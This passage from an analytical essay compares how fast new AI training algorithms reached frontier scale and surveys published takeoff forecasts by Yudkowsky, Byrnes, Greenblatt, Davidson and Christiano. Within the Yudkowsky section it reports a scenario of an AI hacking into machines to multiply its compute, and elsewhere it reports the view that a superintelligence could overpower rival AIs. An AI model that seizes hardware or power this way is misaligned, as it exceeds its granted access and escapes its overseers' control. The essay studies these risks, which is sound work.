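Most other leading developers were about as fast. Google released an experimental reasoning model in December 2024, Moonshot released one on the same day as R1, and Anthropic and xAI followed in February 2025. Developers then scaled up this training. OpenAI said that o3 used about ten times as much training compute as o1, and in July 2025 xAI said that it had used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining. Reasoning training therefore went from its first public model to one of the largest training runs in about ten months.

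The method behind OpenAI's first reasoning model may have needed less hardware at first than the company's other projects. Lockwood infers that OpenAI trained the model on a smaller, older machine than GPT-4.5, because the two models came out too close together to have shared one and Microsoft had not mentioned a second giant machine. This evidence is circumstantial, but it fits a method that builds on a finished base model.

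### Whether large companies overtake the inventor

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on LessWrong, argues that a better algorithm would not let a small company overtake the owners of the largest data centre sites. An algorithm that beats today's methods with little compute should do even better with more. A gigawatt site costs about $45 billion and takes one to two years to build, so even a newcomer with a country's budget could not catch up sooner. By then the established companies would have reproduced the algorithm and run it at larger scale. Nesov gives the example of reasoning training, which all the leading companies quickly adopted.

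Rivals took two to six months to copy o1, although OpenAI had kept its method secret, which supports his view. But several teams were already working on similar ideas, so the most useful thing they learned from o1 may have been that the approach worked. A finished product would reveal much less about an algorithm unlike anything other developers had tried.

The reasoning case is weaker evidence of who ends up ahead. OpenAI was already one of the largest companies, so there was no small inventor to overtake. DeepSeek had much less compute than OpenAI, yet its R1 model came close to the frontier. Compute probably mattered more later, when OpenAI and xAI scaled up reasoning training. Kimi's K3 was also close to the frontier when it came out in July 2026, but Kimi concedes that it trailed the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

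Muon is closer to the situation Nesov describes, because it came out of a contest that ran on eight GPUs. Moonshot, the first company known to have scaled it up, has far less compute than the American leaders. Those leaders may also have used Muon, but they rarely publish such details, so this case is inconclusive.

A newcomer could also rent a site. Outside companies already use Colossus 2, and a convincing test result might persuade an owner to free up more capacity. The one to two years it takes to build a site protect the incumbents only if none of them will rent to the newcomer or buy the algorithm. Whether the inventor or a copier is first to run the algorithm across a whole site hardly changes the total delay, since copying seems to add months at most.

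### The cases side by side

| Algorithm | First published | In a model near the frontier | Delay | Second developer | Growth from first test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | June 2017 | GPT-3, May 2020 | 35 months | Huawei, April 2021 | 14,000 times the compute |
| Muon | Late 2024 | Kimi K2, July 2025 | 7–9 months | Zhipu AI, July 2025 | At least 350,000 times the compute |
| Reasoning training | September 2024 | o1, September 2024 | None visible | DeepSeek, January 2025 | Unknown |
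| DeepSeek's sparse attention | February 2025 | V3.2-Exp, September 2025 | 7 months | Zhipu AI, 2026 | 25 times the weights |
| DeepSeek's hyper-connections | December 2025 | DeepSeek-V4, by June 2026 | Up to 6 months | Not known | 59 times the weights |
| Attention Residuals | March 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4 months | Not known | 58 times the weights |

Compute grew by more than the number of weights, because it also depends on the amount of training text. For the 2025 and 2026 architectures, the comparison starts from the largest published test and leaves out smaller ones.

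Some of these delays are underestimated because they are measured from publication. OpenAI published nothing about o1's training before its release, so its delay appears to be zero. But press reports in November 2023 described an OpenAI project called Q* that solved school mathematics problems, and later reports linked it to the work behind o1. If those later reports are right, at least ten months of work preceded the release. A developer that discovers a much better algorithm would have even more reason to keep it secret, and outsiders could tell only when the delay ended.

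The table also contains only successes. Liu and colleagues cite ten papers on methods that seemed able to beat AdamW, and only Muon is in the table. Keller Jordan, who led the work on Muon, thinks that good results in a paper are weak evidence that such a method works. varunneal quotes him as writing, "I only trust speedruns." A developer with ten promising algorithms also has to spend time on those that fail, and the times in the table don't include this.

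The table also leaves out algorithms that succeed slowly, especially recent ones. A method from early 2026 can appear only if developers adopted it within months, and one that needs five years could not be added until 2031. Google researchers published the modern form of the mixture of experts in January 2017, but it became standard in leading models only about seven years later.

These delays are also too long to be a good guide to a hardware overhang for other reasons. The early ones include time spent building machines. In the later cases the gains were modest, so developers could wait for their next planned model. Suppose a site is 30 days into a 90-day run when its owner learns of an algorithm with Muon's gain of 1.9×, and that testing and porting would take another 30 days. A new run would need 47 days, so the improved model would be ready after 77 days. The old run would finish in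 60, so it would make sense to leave it alone. With a gain of ten, the new run would need only 9 days and could finish after 39, so interrupting the old run would make sense. No developer is known to have faced a gain that large and immediately given a whole site to the new algorithm.

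## Forecasts of the delay, from hours to years

Nobody seems to have published a forecast of how long one new algorithm would take to fill a gigawatt site or a million accelerators. The well-known forecasts concern takeoff, the passage from AI at or below human level to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything. Their starting points vary, from when an AI can first improve itself, to when a new kind of AI first looks impressive, to when AI systems take over AI research altogether. Most don't match the delay considered here, because they include time for further discoveries and leave out porting and launch. They are still useful because each depends on an assumption about at least one of the five stages.

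### Yudkowsky and MIRI

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superhuman AI for more than two decades. In blog posts from 2008, he expected AI to gain ability over weeks or hours rather than years or decades. His main reason was self-improvement, since a better AI is also better at improving AI. He also expected AI to gain hardware quickly. Our ancestors' brains grew about fivefold in five million years, he wrote, while a successful AI might expand onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

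In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI on a thousand processors improves itself so slowly that the changes it has planned will take 50 years. It then rents or hacks into enough machines to have 10,000 times as much computing power. Yudkowsky allowed that this might make the AI improve itself only ten times as fast, so the changes would still take five years. The process becomes fast only if each improvement leads to more improvements. He thought extra hardware made this more likely, because each improvement to the code would then run on 10,000 times as many processors.

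Yudkowsky declined to put numbers on the speed of a takeoff. A reader objected that someone who can't do so can't rule out a takeoff of six months. Yudkowsky answered that human timescales are a narrow range of the possible speeds, so an AI would probably be either much slower or much faster. This argument is weak for the early part of the process, when people still do the research and build the machines.

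Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compared AI self-improvement to a nuclear reactor, whose behaviour depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average. In the first reactor, in 1942, this number was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. With the same average, it would have doubled every tenth of a second if a small share of the neutrons were not released late. An AI that uses its gains to improve itself further might likewise stall, improve steadily or improve explosively, depending on how much further improvement each gain produces.

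In the explosive case, the AI rewrites its own software or gets access to vastly more hardware, without waiting for new chip factories. A footnote describes a case even closer to a hardware overhang, in which some "incautious group" with a lot of computing power gets excited about early results and runs the AI on a hundred thousand times as much computing power as before. Colossus 2 has about a hundred thousand times as many accelerators as a four-chip experiment, so a jump of this size is now physically possible. Yudkowsky gave neither a probability nor a duration for it. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, sums up Yudkowsky's view as anything from a few hours to a few years, depending on the starting point chosen.

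The more recent page on hardware overhang from the website for If Anyone Builds It, a book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's Nate Soares, gives no figure either. It argues that intelligence probably has thresholds. The change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was gradual for those living through it but quick by evolutionary standards, and industrialisation was quicker still. Other animals had no time to adapt to either. The page also notes that a data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much power as a large light bulb. A gigawatt would be enough for ten million people at 100 watts each, so AI could in principle become far more efficient, but this comparison doesn't show how long that would take.

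In most of these scenarios, an AI gets smarter as soon as it has more hardware. With today's models, more machines allow more copies or longer thinking, but a large gain in ability usually takes more training. One of Yudkowsky's readers anticipated this in 2008, when he or she suspected that a working AI would have little code and that its mind would consist mostly of learned coefficients. Yudkowsky's shortest times therefore depend most on whether the AI can skip training.

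### A calculation for a million GPUs

*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a LessWrong post written when GPT-4 was the largest known model, comes closest to giving an estimate for a million accelerators. It describes a takeoff within days as possible but unlikely. Each round of self-improvement needs a new training run, so a round takes at least as long as the run. The world had fewer than a million high-end GPUs at the time, and the post puts their combined output at about 10²⁶ FLOP a day.

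By extrapolation, a million current accelerators at 35% utilisation would perform 7.6 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations a day. This agrees with the post's figure partly by luck, because the post assumes slower chips, but running at full peak speed.

From estimates of how much computation a brain does in about 32 years, the post concludes that training a human-level AI takes 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP. It assumes that each further level of ability takes ten times as much. At 10²⁶ FLOP a day, the runs would last this long:

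| Training run | If human level takes 10²⁴ FLOP | If human level takes 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| First level above human | 2.4 hours | 10 days |
| Second level | 1 day | 100 days |
| Third level | 10 days | 2.7 years |

The post says that a week might be enough for three levels in the fast scenario but not quite enough for one in the slow scenario. By its own daily figure, three levels would take 11 days in the fast scenario, so its estimate of a week is slightly too short.

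The author thinks a fast takeoff is unlikely because it needs four things at once. The AI must control most of the world's best GPUs for at least a day, have a huge design advantage over every other team, be able to train across the planet with little loss of efficiency, and have needed little compute to reach human level. If training works badly over long distances, usable compute falls by a factor of 10 to 100, and each round takes longer by the same factor.

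Most of these conditions are already met in a hardware overhang on a single site. The owner has the chips in one place, and the new algorithm provides the advantage in design. The only unknown is the cost of reaching human level with an algorithm that nobody has discovered yet.

The post's main argument is that such an algorithm probably doesn't exist. Evolution produced similar brains several times, and AI researchers have since rediscovered much the same methods. Video game programmers also needed only a few years to use the full capacity of each new generation of hardware, which suggests that large amounts of unused capacity rarely go unnoticed for long. This is a good reason to doubt that there will be a large overhang, but it doesn't help estimate how long the delay would be if there were one. The calculation covers only training and treats it as pure arithmetic, with no stalls or minimum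 number of steps.

### Byrnes on brain-like AI

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for the sake of AI safety, makes the most detailed case for a fast takeoff. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues that language models will never reach superintelligence, but that a different kind of AI that learns as the brain does will. He thinks it will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years. He measures the delay from shortly before this AI first does something impressive, while it still looks irrelevant, to superintelligence. He estimates that this will take between zero and two years in total. It would require 0 to 30 person-years of research (fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years), and a training run from random weights to adult human level would take "maybe a couple weeks".

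Byrnes's low research estimate comes from his belief in a fairly simple core of intelligence. The human cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and he regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm. The plan for the whole brain fits into a small genome. People invented farming, science and rockets, all with the same brain design. He concludes that an AI with the right algorithm wouldn't need separate research for each new field, because it could work things out for itself as people do.

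He also expects most of the difficulty to come before the delay being forecast here begins. Language models became useful quickly by imitating human text, which also limits how far they can go. A brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's program AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. By the time it could do anything that language models can't, nearly all the necessary components would exist, and whatever had brought it to human level would also take it further.

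He argues that anyone who expects a slower transition has to name an obstacle that would let the new AI do impressive work but keep it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't think of one. If researchers got stuck, they could consult some 100,000 existing papers on how the brain works.

Byrnes contrasts his 30 person-years with *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI development in which the same step takes millions of person-years. One of that scenario's authors replied that so many researchers working in parallel would achieve much less than the total suggests, but still thinks the step needs at least thousands of person-years. In July 2026 Byrnes responded to the argument that language models improved through a long series of small algorithmic gains. He thinks people exaggerate this, and that to the extent it's true, it's because language models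 need huge amounts of data and compute, which a brain-like AI wouldn't need.

His figure for training depends on separate assumptions. He guesses that training will take less than a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. A thousandth of GPT-4's compute is 2 × 10²² FLOP, which a million accelerators could do in 23 seconds if the work divided perfectly. That is another extrapolation; he has about ten H100s in mind. At 35% utilisation, ten would need 66 days, and finishing in two weeks would take nearly 50 H100s. Almost any AI company could afford this much compute.

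Gaining experience takes longer. Byrnes assumes that the AI could develop more than 100 times as fast as a person, because chips are faster than neurons, the AI can have many experiences in parallel, and people learn inefficiently. At 100 times human speed, 20 years of human development would take about ten weeks, and finishing in two weeks would require about 520 times human speed. A huge site would help only if the algorithm could combine many simultaneous experiences into one set of weights, and nobody can measure that before the algorithm exists.

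Byrnes also assumes that researchers will have made the algorithm fast and parallel while it still looked irrelevant. He argues that nobody would start a year-long training run if a few months of engineering could make it much shorter. This is reasonable, but those months may be part of the delay being forecast.

He expects rollout to add no delay, because superintelligence would probably arrive before the developers had put the new AI to any use. Engineers would rather improve the model than prepare it for customers, and their costs would be so low that they wouldn't need the revenue. A developer with a long lead and good secrecy could choose to slow down, but he thinks this would add months at most.

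At the lower end of his range, a single training run passes both "impressive" and "superintelligent", perhaps within the same week. The upper end allows for further ideas and several runs. His estimate therefore depends most on validation, particularly on whether an algorithm that works a little needs much more research before it works very well. The brain shows that a compact algorithm for general intelligence exists, but it is much weaker evidence that researchers who have found part of it will soon find the rest.

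### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied to Byrnes in the comments on the post. Greenblatt expects researchers to have a poor version of any new algorithm before a good one, and he expects the poor version to need enormous amounts of compute. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, someone would use a large cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

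Large data centres matter more in his account than in Byrnes's. Suppose the early version needs 1,000 times as much compute as a person does while growing up. An estimate from the same discussion puts a human lifetime at roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so the run would take 3 × 10²⁶. A million accelerators could do this in about four days, again extrapolating and assuming no stalls. Greenblatt notes that developers could scale up quickly if the sites built for language models still existed. Once those were fully used, progress would depend on better algorithms and new chips, and making more chips could be much slower.

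A simple core, he adds, doesn't guarantee quick results. Someone could explain the essentials of a modern language model in 30 pages, yet they took many years of research to work out. Developers could also combine the new algorithm with imitation. If a brain-like AI trained on the best human data with 10²⁶ FLOP, it would be useful earlier and at a lower level of ability, and the transition to superintelligence would be more gradual.

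Byrnes doubts that imitation would help. He thinks that automatically repeating what another person says in the same situation would get in the way of understanding, and that predicting what the person will say is a different, useful skill. He expects any system that relies on imitation to be no better than a language model, and his forecast concerns only what happens after an AI has surpassed language models. Greenblatt answers that language models trained on large amounts of code also get better at many other things, so they learn more from imitation than how to copy.

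Another reader argued that evolution can keep an improvement only if it is immediately useful. If the brain's algorithm consists of, say, 20 innovations, each must have helped by itself, so researchers who find them one at a time should see a series of steadily better AIs. Someone else objected that engineers who copy a finished steam engine part by part may have nothing that works until they add the last part. Both seem right, because progress would be gradual if researchers invented the parts themselves and sudden if they copied them from the brain. Byrnes expects at least some copying.

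Both men also cite the game of Go. Byrnes takes AlphaZero as showing that reaching the level of a skilled player is hard but going beyond it is easy. Greenblatt looked at the training curve of a related program, AlphaGo Zero. Between hours 15 and 40 of one run, it went from about the level of the world's 1,000th best player to somewhat above the best. This is a measured case of an AI passing the top of the human range in about a day, but he warns that it exaggerates the speed. The strongest version had a larger model and seems to have needed more compute to make the same improvement. Earlier Go programs had spent years within the human range. A game is also an easy case, since a computer can play it millions of times and get an unambiguous result each time.

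He estimates that AlphaZero improved by roughly two to four standard deviations for every tenfold increase in compute. A player two standard deviations above average is better than about 98% of players. Climbing another 5.5 standard deviations from there, to far beyond the best human, would take 30 to 300 times as much compute. For more general AI at the level of top experts, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, so the same climb would take about 38,000 times as much.

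These rates affect how much a large site could improve a system in a single run. If training the first expert-level system took 10²⁶ FLOP, a million accelerators could give its successor 68 times as much compute in 90 days. Extrapolating at 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute, this would add about 2.2 standard deviations, a large but limited gain. At the rates for Go, it would add 3.7 to 7.3, enough for the successor to far surpass the best people after one run.

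Greenblatt gave rough probabilities for sudden progress:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| A small team with the equivalent of fewer than 32 H100s goes from unimpressive AI to superintelligence in under two weeks, before a larger group builds powerful AI | 3% |
| A sudden jump worth at least two years of progress, before AI can fully automate AI research | 10% |
| The same jump at any time before extremely capable superintelligence | 20% |

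The first figure is based on the assumption that other groups aren't deliberately holding back, and he calls it unstable. The second figure comes closest to estimating the probability of a large hardware overhang. He equates two years of progress with a 400-fold increase in effective compute, which would correspond to an algorithm with a compute-equivalent gain of 400.

Greenblatt thinks AI would take "months or maybe weeks", not days, to pass through the human range, even if progress sped up sharply around human level. He mostly expects a slower takeoff of six months to a few years, with some chance of about a decade. He also counts the huge investment in AI as mild evidence for a gradual takeoff, favouring it by about two to one, because such spending is likely if takeoff is gradual but hard to predict either way if it is sudden.

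Greenblatt's and Byrnes's forecasts both depend most on validation. Greenblatt expects developers to need many rounds of testing and repair, while Byrnes expects few. Experience with earlier algorithms supports Greenblatt's view, since even Muon, a modest change, needed new fixes at almost every size. But Muon and most of the other cases were changes to language models, and Byrnes expects a different kind of AI to behave differently.

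### Davidson's model of repeated retraining

Tom Davidson of Forethought examines how much training time would slow progress once AI systems have taken over all AI research in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note he describes as rough. These systems might improve their own software faster and faster, but each new generation would need training, which currently takes about three months for a leading model. Davidson's timeline covers a long series of discoveries and training runs, whereas a single new algorithm needs only one full run.

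Davidson measures acceleration by how many times software efficiency has to double before progress becomes twice as fast. His best guess is about five, though it could be as low as two or higher than ten. Suppose the first five doublings take four months. The next five then take two months, the five after that take one, and the total stays below eight months no matter how many follow. In the model, ability goes to infinity at eight months, though in reality it would reach some other limit first.

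Retraining adds a second step to every cycle. Suppose developers spend 12 months finding better algorithms and then 3 months training the next model. After five doublings the research takes 6 months, but the cycle shrinks only from 15 months to 9. To halve the cycle, they have to halve the training time as well. One more doubling is enough if they use it to train an equally good model on half the compute instead of a better model on the same compute.

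With retraining, the pace of progress doubles after every six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. If one doubling were enough without retraining, it would take two with retraining, so retraining makes the most difference in the most extreme scenarios.

Davidson also built a spreadsheet model, with a much larger effect. It starts with a human-level AI that took 10²⁹ FLOP and 100 days to train. From then on, half of the compute goes into finding better algorithms and half into further training. In the version without retraining, all of it goes into research and every discovery takes effect at once. The table gives the number of months until ability goes to infinity:

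| Doublings before progress is twice as fast | No retraining | Retraining, first run of 100 days | Retraining, first run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

His main comparison gives 5 months without retraining and 16 with it. It assumes three doublings, which is faster than his best guess of five. The row closest to that guess gives 8 months without retraining and 27 with it. If the first run takes 30 days, retraining roughly doubles the time instead of tripling it.

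Training delays the process so much because the first run was so large. Sixty days later, better algorithms have made each new operation worth four of the original ones, but total effective training has grown by only 60%. After 200 days it has grown 13-fold according to the note's table, but 100-fold according to its text.

The two methods differ in how long training runs last when the explosion starts. In the spreadsheet, AI takes over research suddenly, and software progress becomes about ten times as fast as today while training still takes 100 days. In the simpler argument, progress has been speeding up for a while and developers have kept shortening their runs to match. The runs are therefore already short when progress reaches ten times today's speed, and they slow it down much less.

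A hardware overhang is more like the spreadsheet's case, because the discovery surprises a company used to training runs of several months. But the company could shorten its next run immediately. With a compute-equivalent gain of ten, it could match the old model in 10 days, train a much better one over the full 100 days, or choose a length in between.

All this assumes that a run with half the arithmetic takes half the time. Davidson says that if developers can't parallelise training enough, retraining could slow the process down much more. The limits Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated suggest that this is a serious concern. A dense language model trained with 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 200 days to train efficiently with batches of 4 million tokens, so even the 100-day run at the start of the spreadsheet would be too short. If batches could grow with the amount of data, the minimum would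 be about 5 days. Both numbers are extrapolated far beyond any real run and leave out the waiting times of reinforcement learning.

The note leaves out improvements that need no new base model, such as faster inference and better post-training, which Davidson thinks could allow a very fast takeoff. His results depend mostly on the training stage and whether developers can keep shortening it.

### The gradual view

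The researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known case for a slower takeoff in his essay "Takeoff speeds". He expects world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Growth would therefore reach about 19% a year, far above anything in modern history, before it reached 100%. People would live through years of obvious upheaval before superintelligence arrived.

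The argument, as Byrnes restates it, is that AI might one day surpass people because it can be larger, run faster and copy itself, but that developers can use these advantages before AI reaches human level to make up for what it still lacks. A company with a mediocre algorithm and a million accelerators will run that algorithm on all of them rather than wait for a better one. When the better algorithm comes, the company has already made the easy gains from hardware, so the new system is only somewhat better than the one it replaces.

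Gradual progress would shrink the overhang more than it would shorten the delay, because switching the chips to an algorithm only slightly better than the last never brings a sudden leap. Gundlach and colleagues measured small gains from most single changes to language models, which fits the gradual view, but the transformer is an exception.

Christiano also doubts that a valuable breakthrough would lie undiscovered for long while so many people are looking for it. Byrnes concedes that this rarely happens, but he names a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin, which people could have invented many years earlier. He adds that mathematicians still haven't proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture with a million-dollar prize. These examples show that such delays are possible, but we can't infer from them how common delays are in a field where companies spend hundreds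 of billions of dollars, far more than has gone into improving suitcases.

The two also disagree about what happens to unused opportunities, which they call "free energy". These include profitable business ideas, poorly protected computers and chips whose prices haven't yet been bid up. Christiano hopes that well-behaved AI systems will take most of them before a dangerous one can. Byrnes answers that a much more capable AI would find opportunities its predecessors couldn't see. He thinks the first superintelligence could outbid or overpower all the other AIs, even after five years of mediocre AI all over the world. He says splitting the rise in capability into three or five steps wouldn't help, because at least one step would still be big enough for this to happen.

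On a single site, the delay also depends on how many discoveries the improvement comes from. Four successive gains the size of Muon's, 1.9× each, multiply to about 13×. If each arrived in time for the next 90-day training run, the site would need about a year to benefit from all four. A single discovery with the same total gain would deliver it in one run. In the gradual case, outsiders would see three intermediate models first, if the developer released them.

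Christiano measures takeoff by world output, which rises only once companies and customers use AI on a large scale, so his forecast depends most on rollout. If developers used each new system only for their own research, there would be much less warning from the economy, and the rise could look sudden from outside even if every step inside the company had been small.
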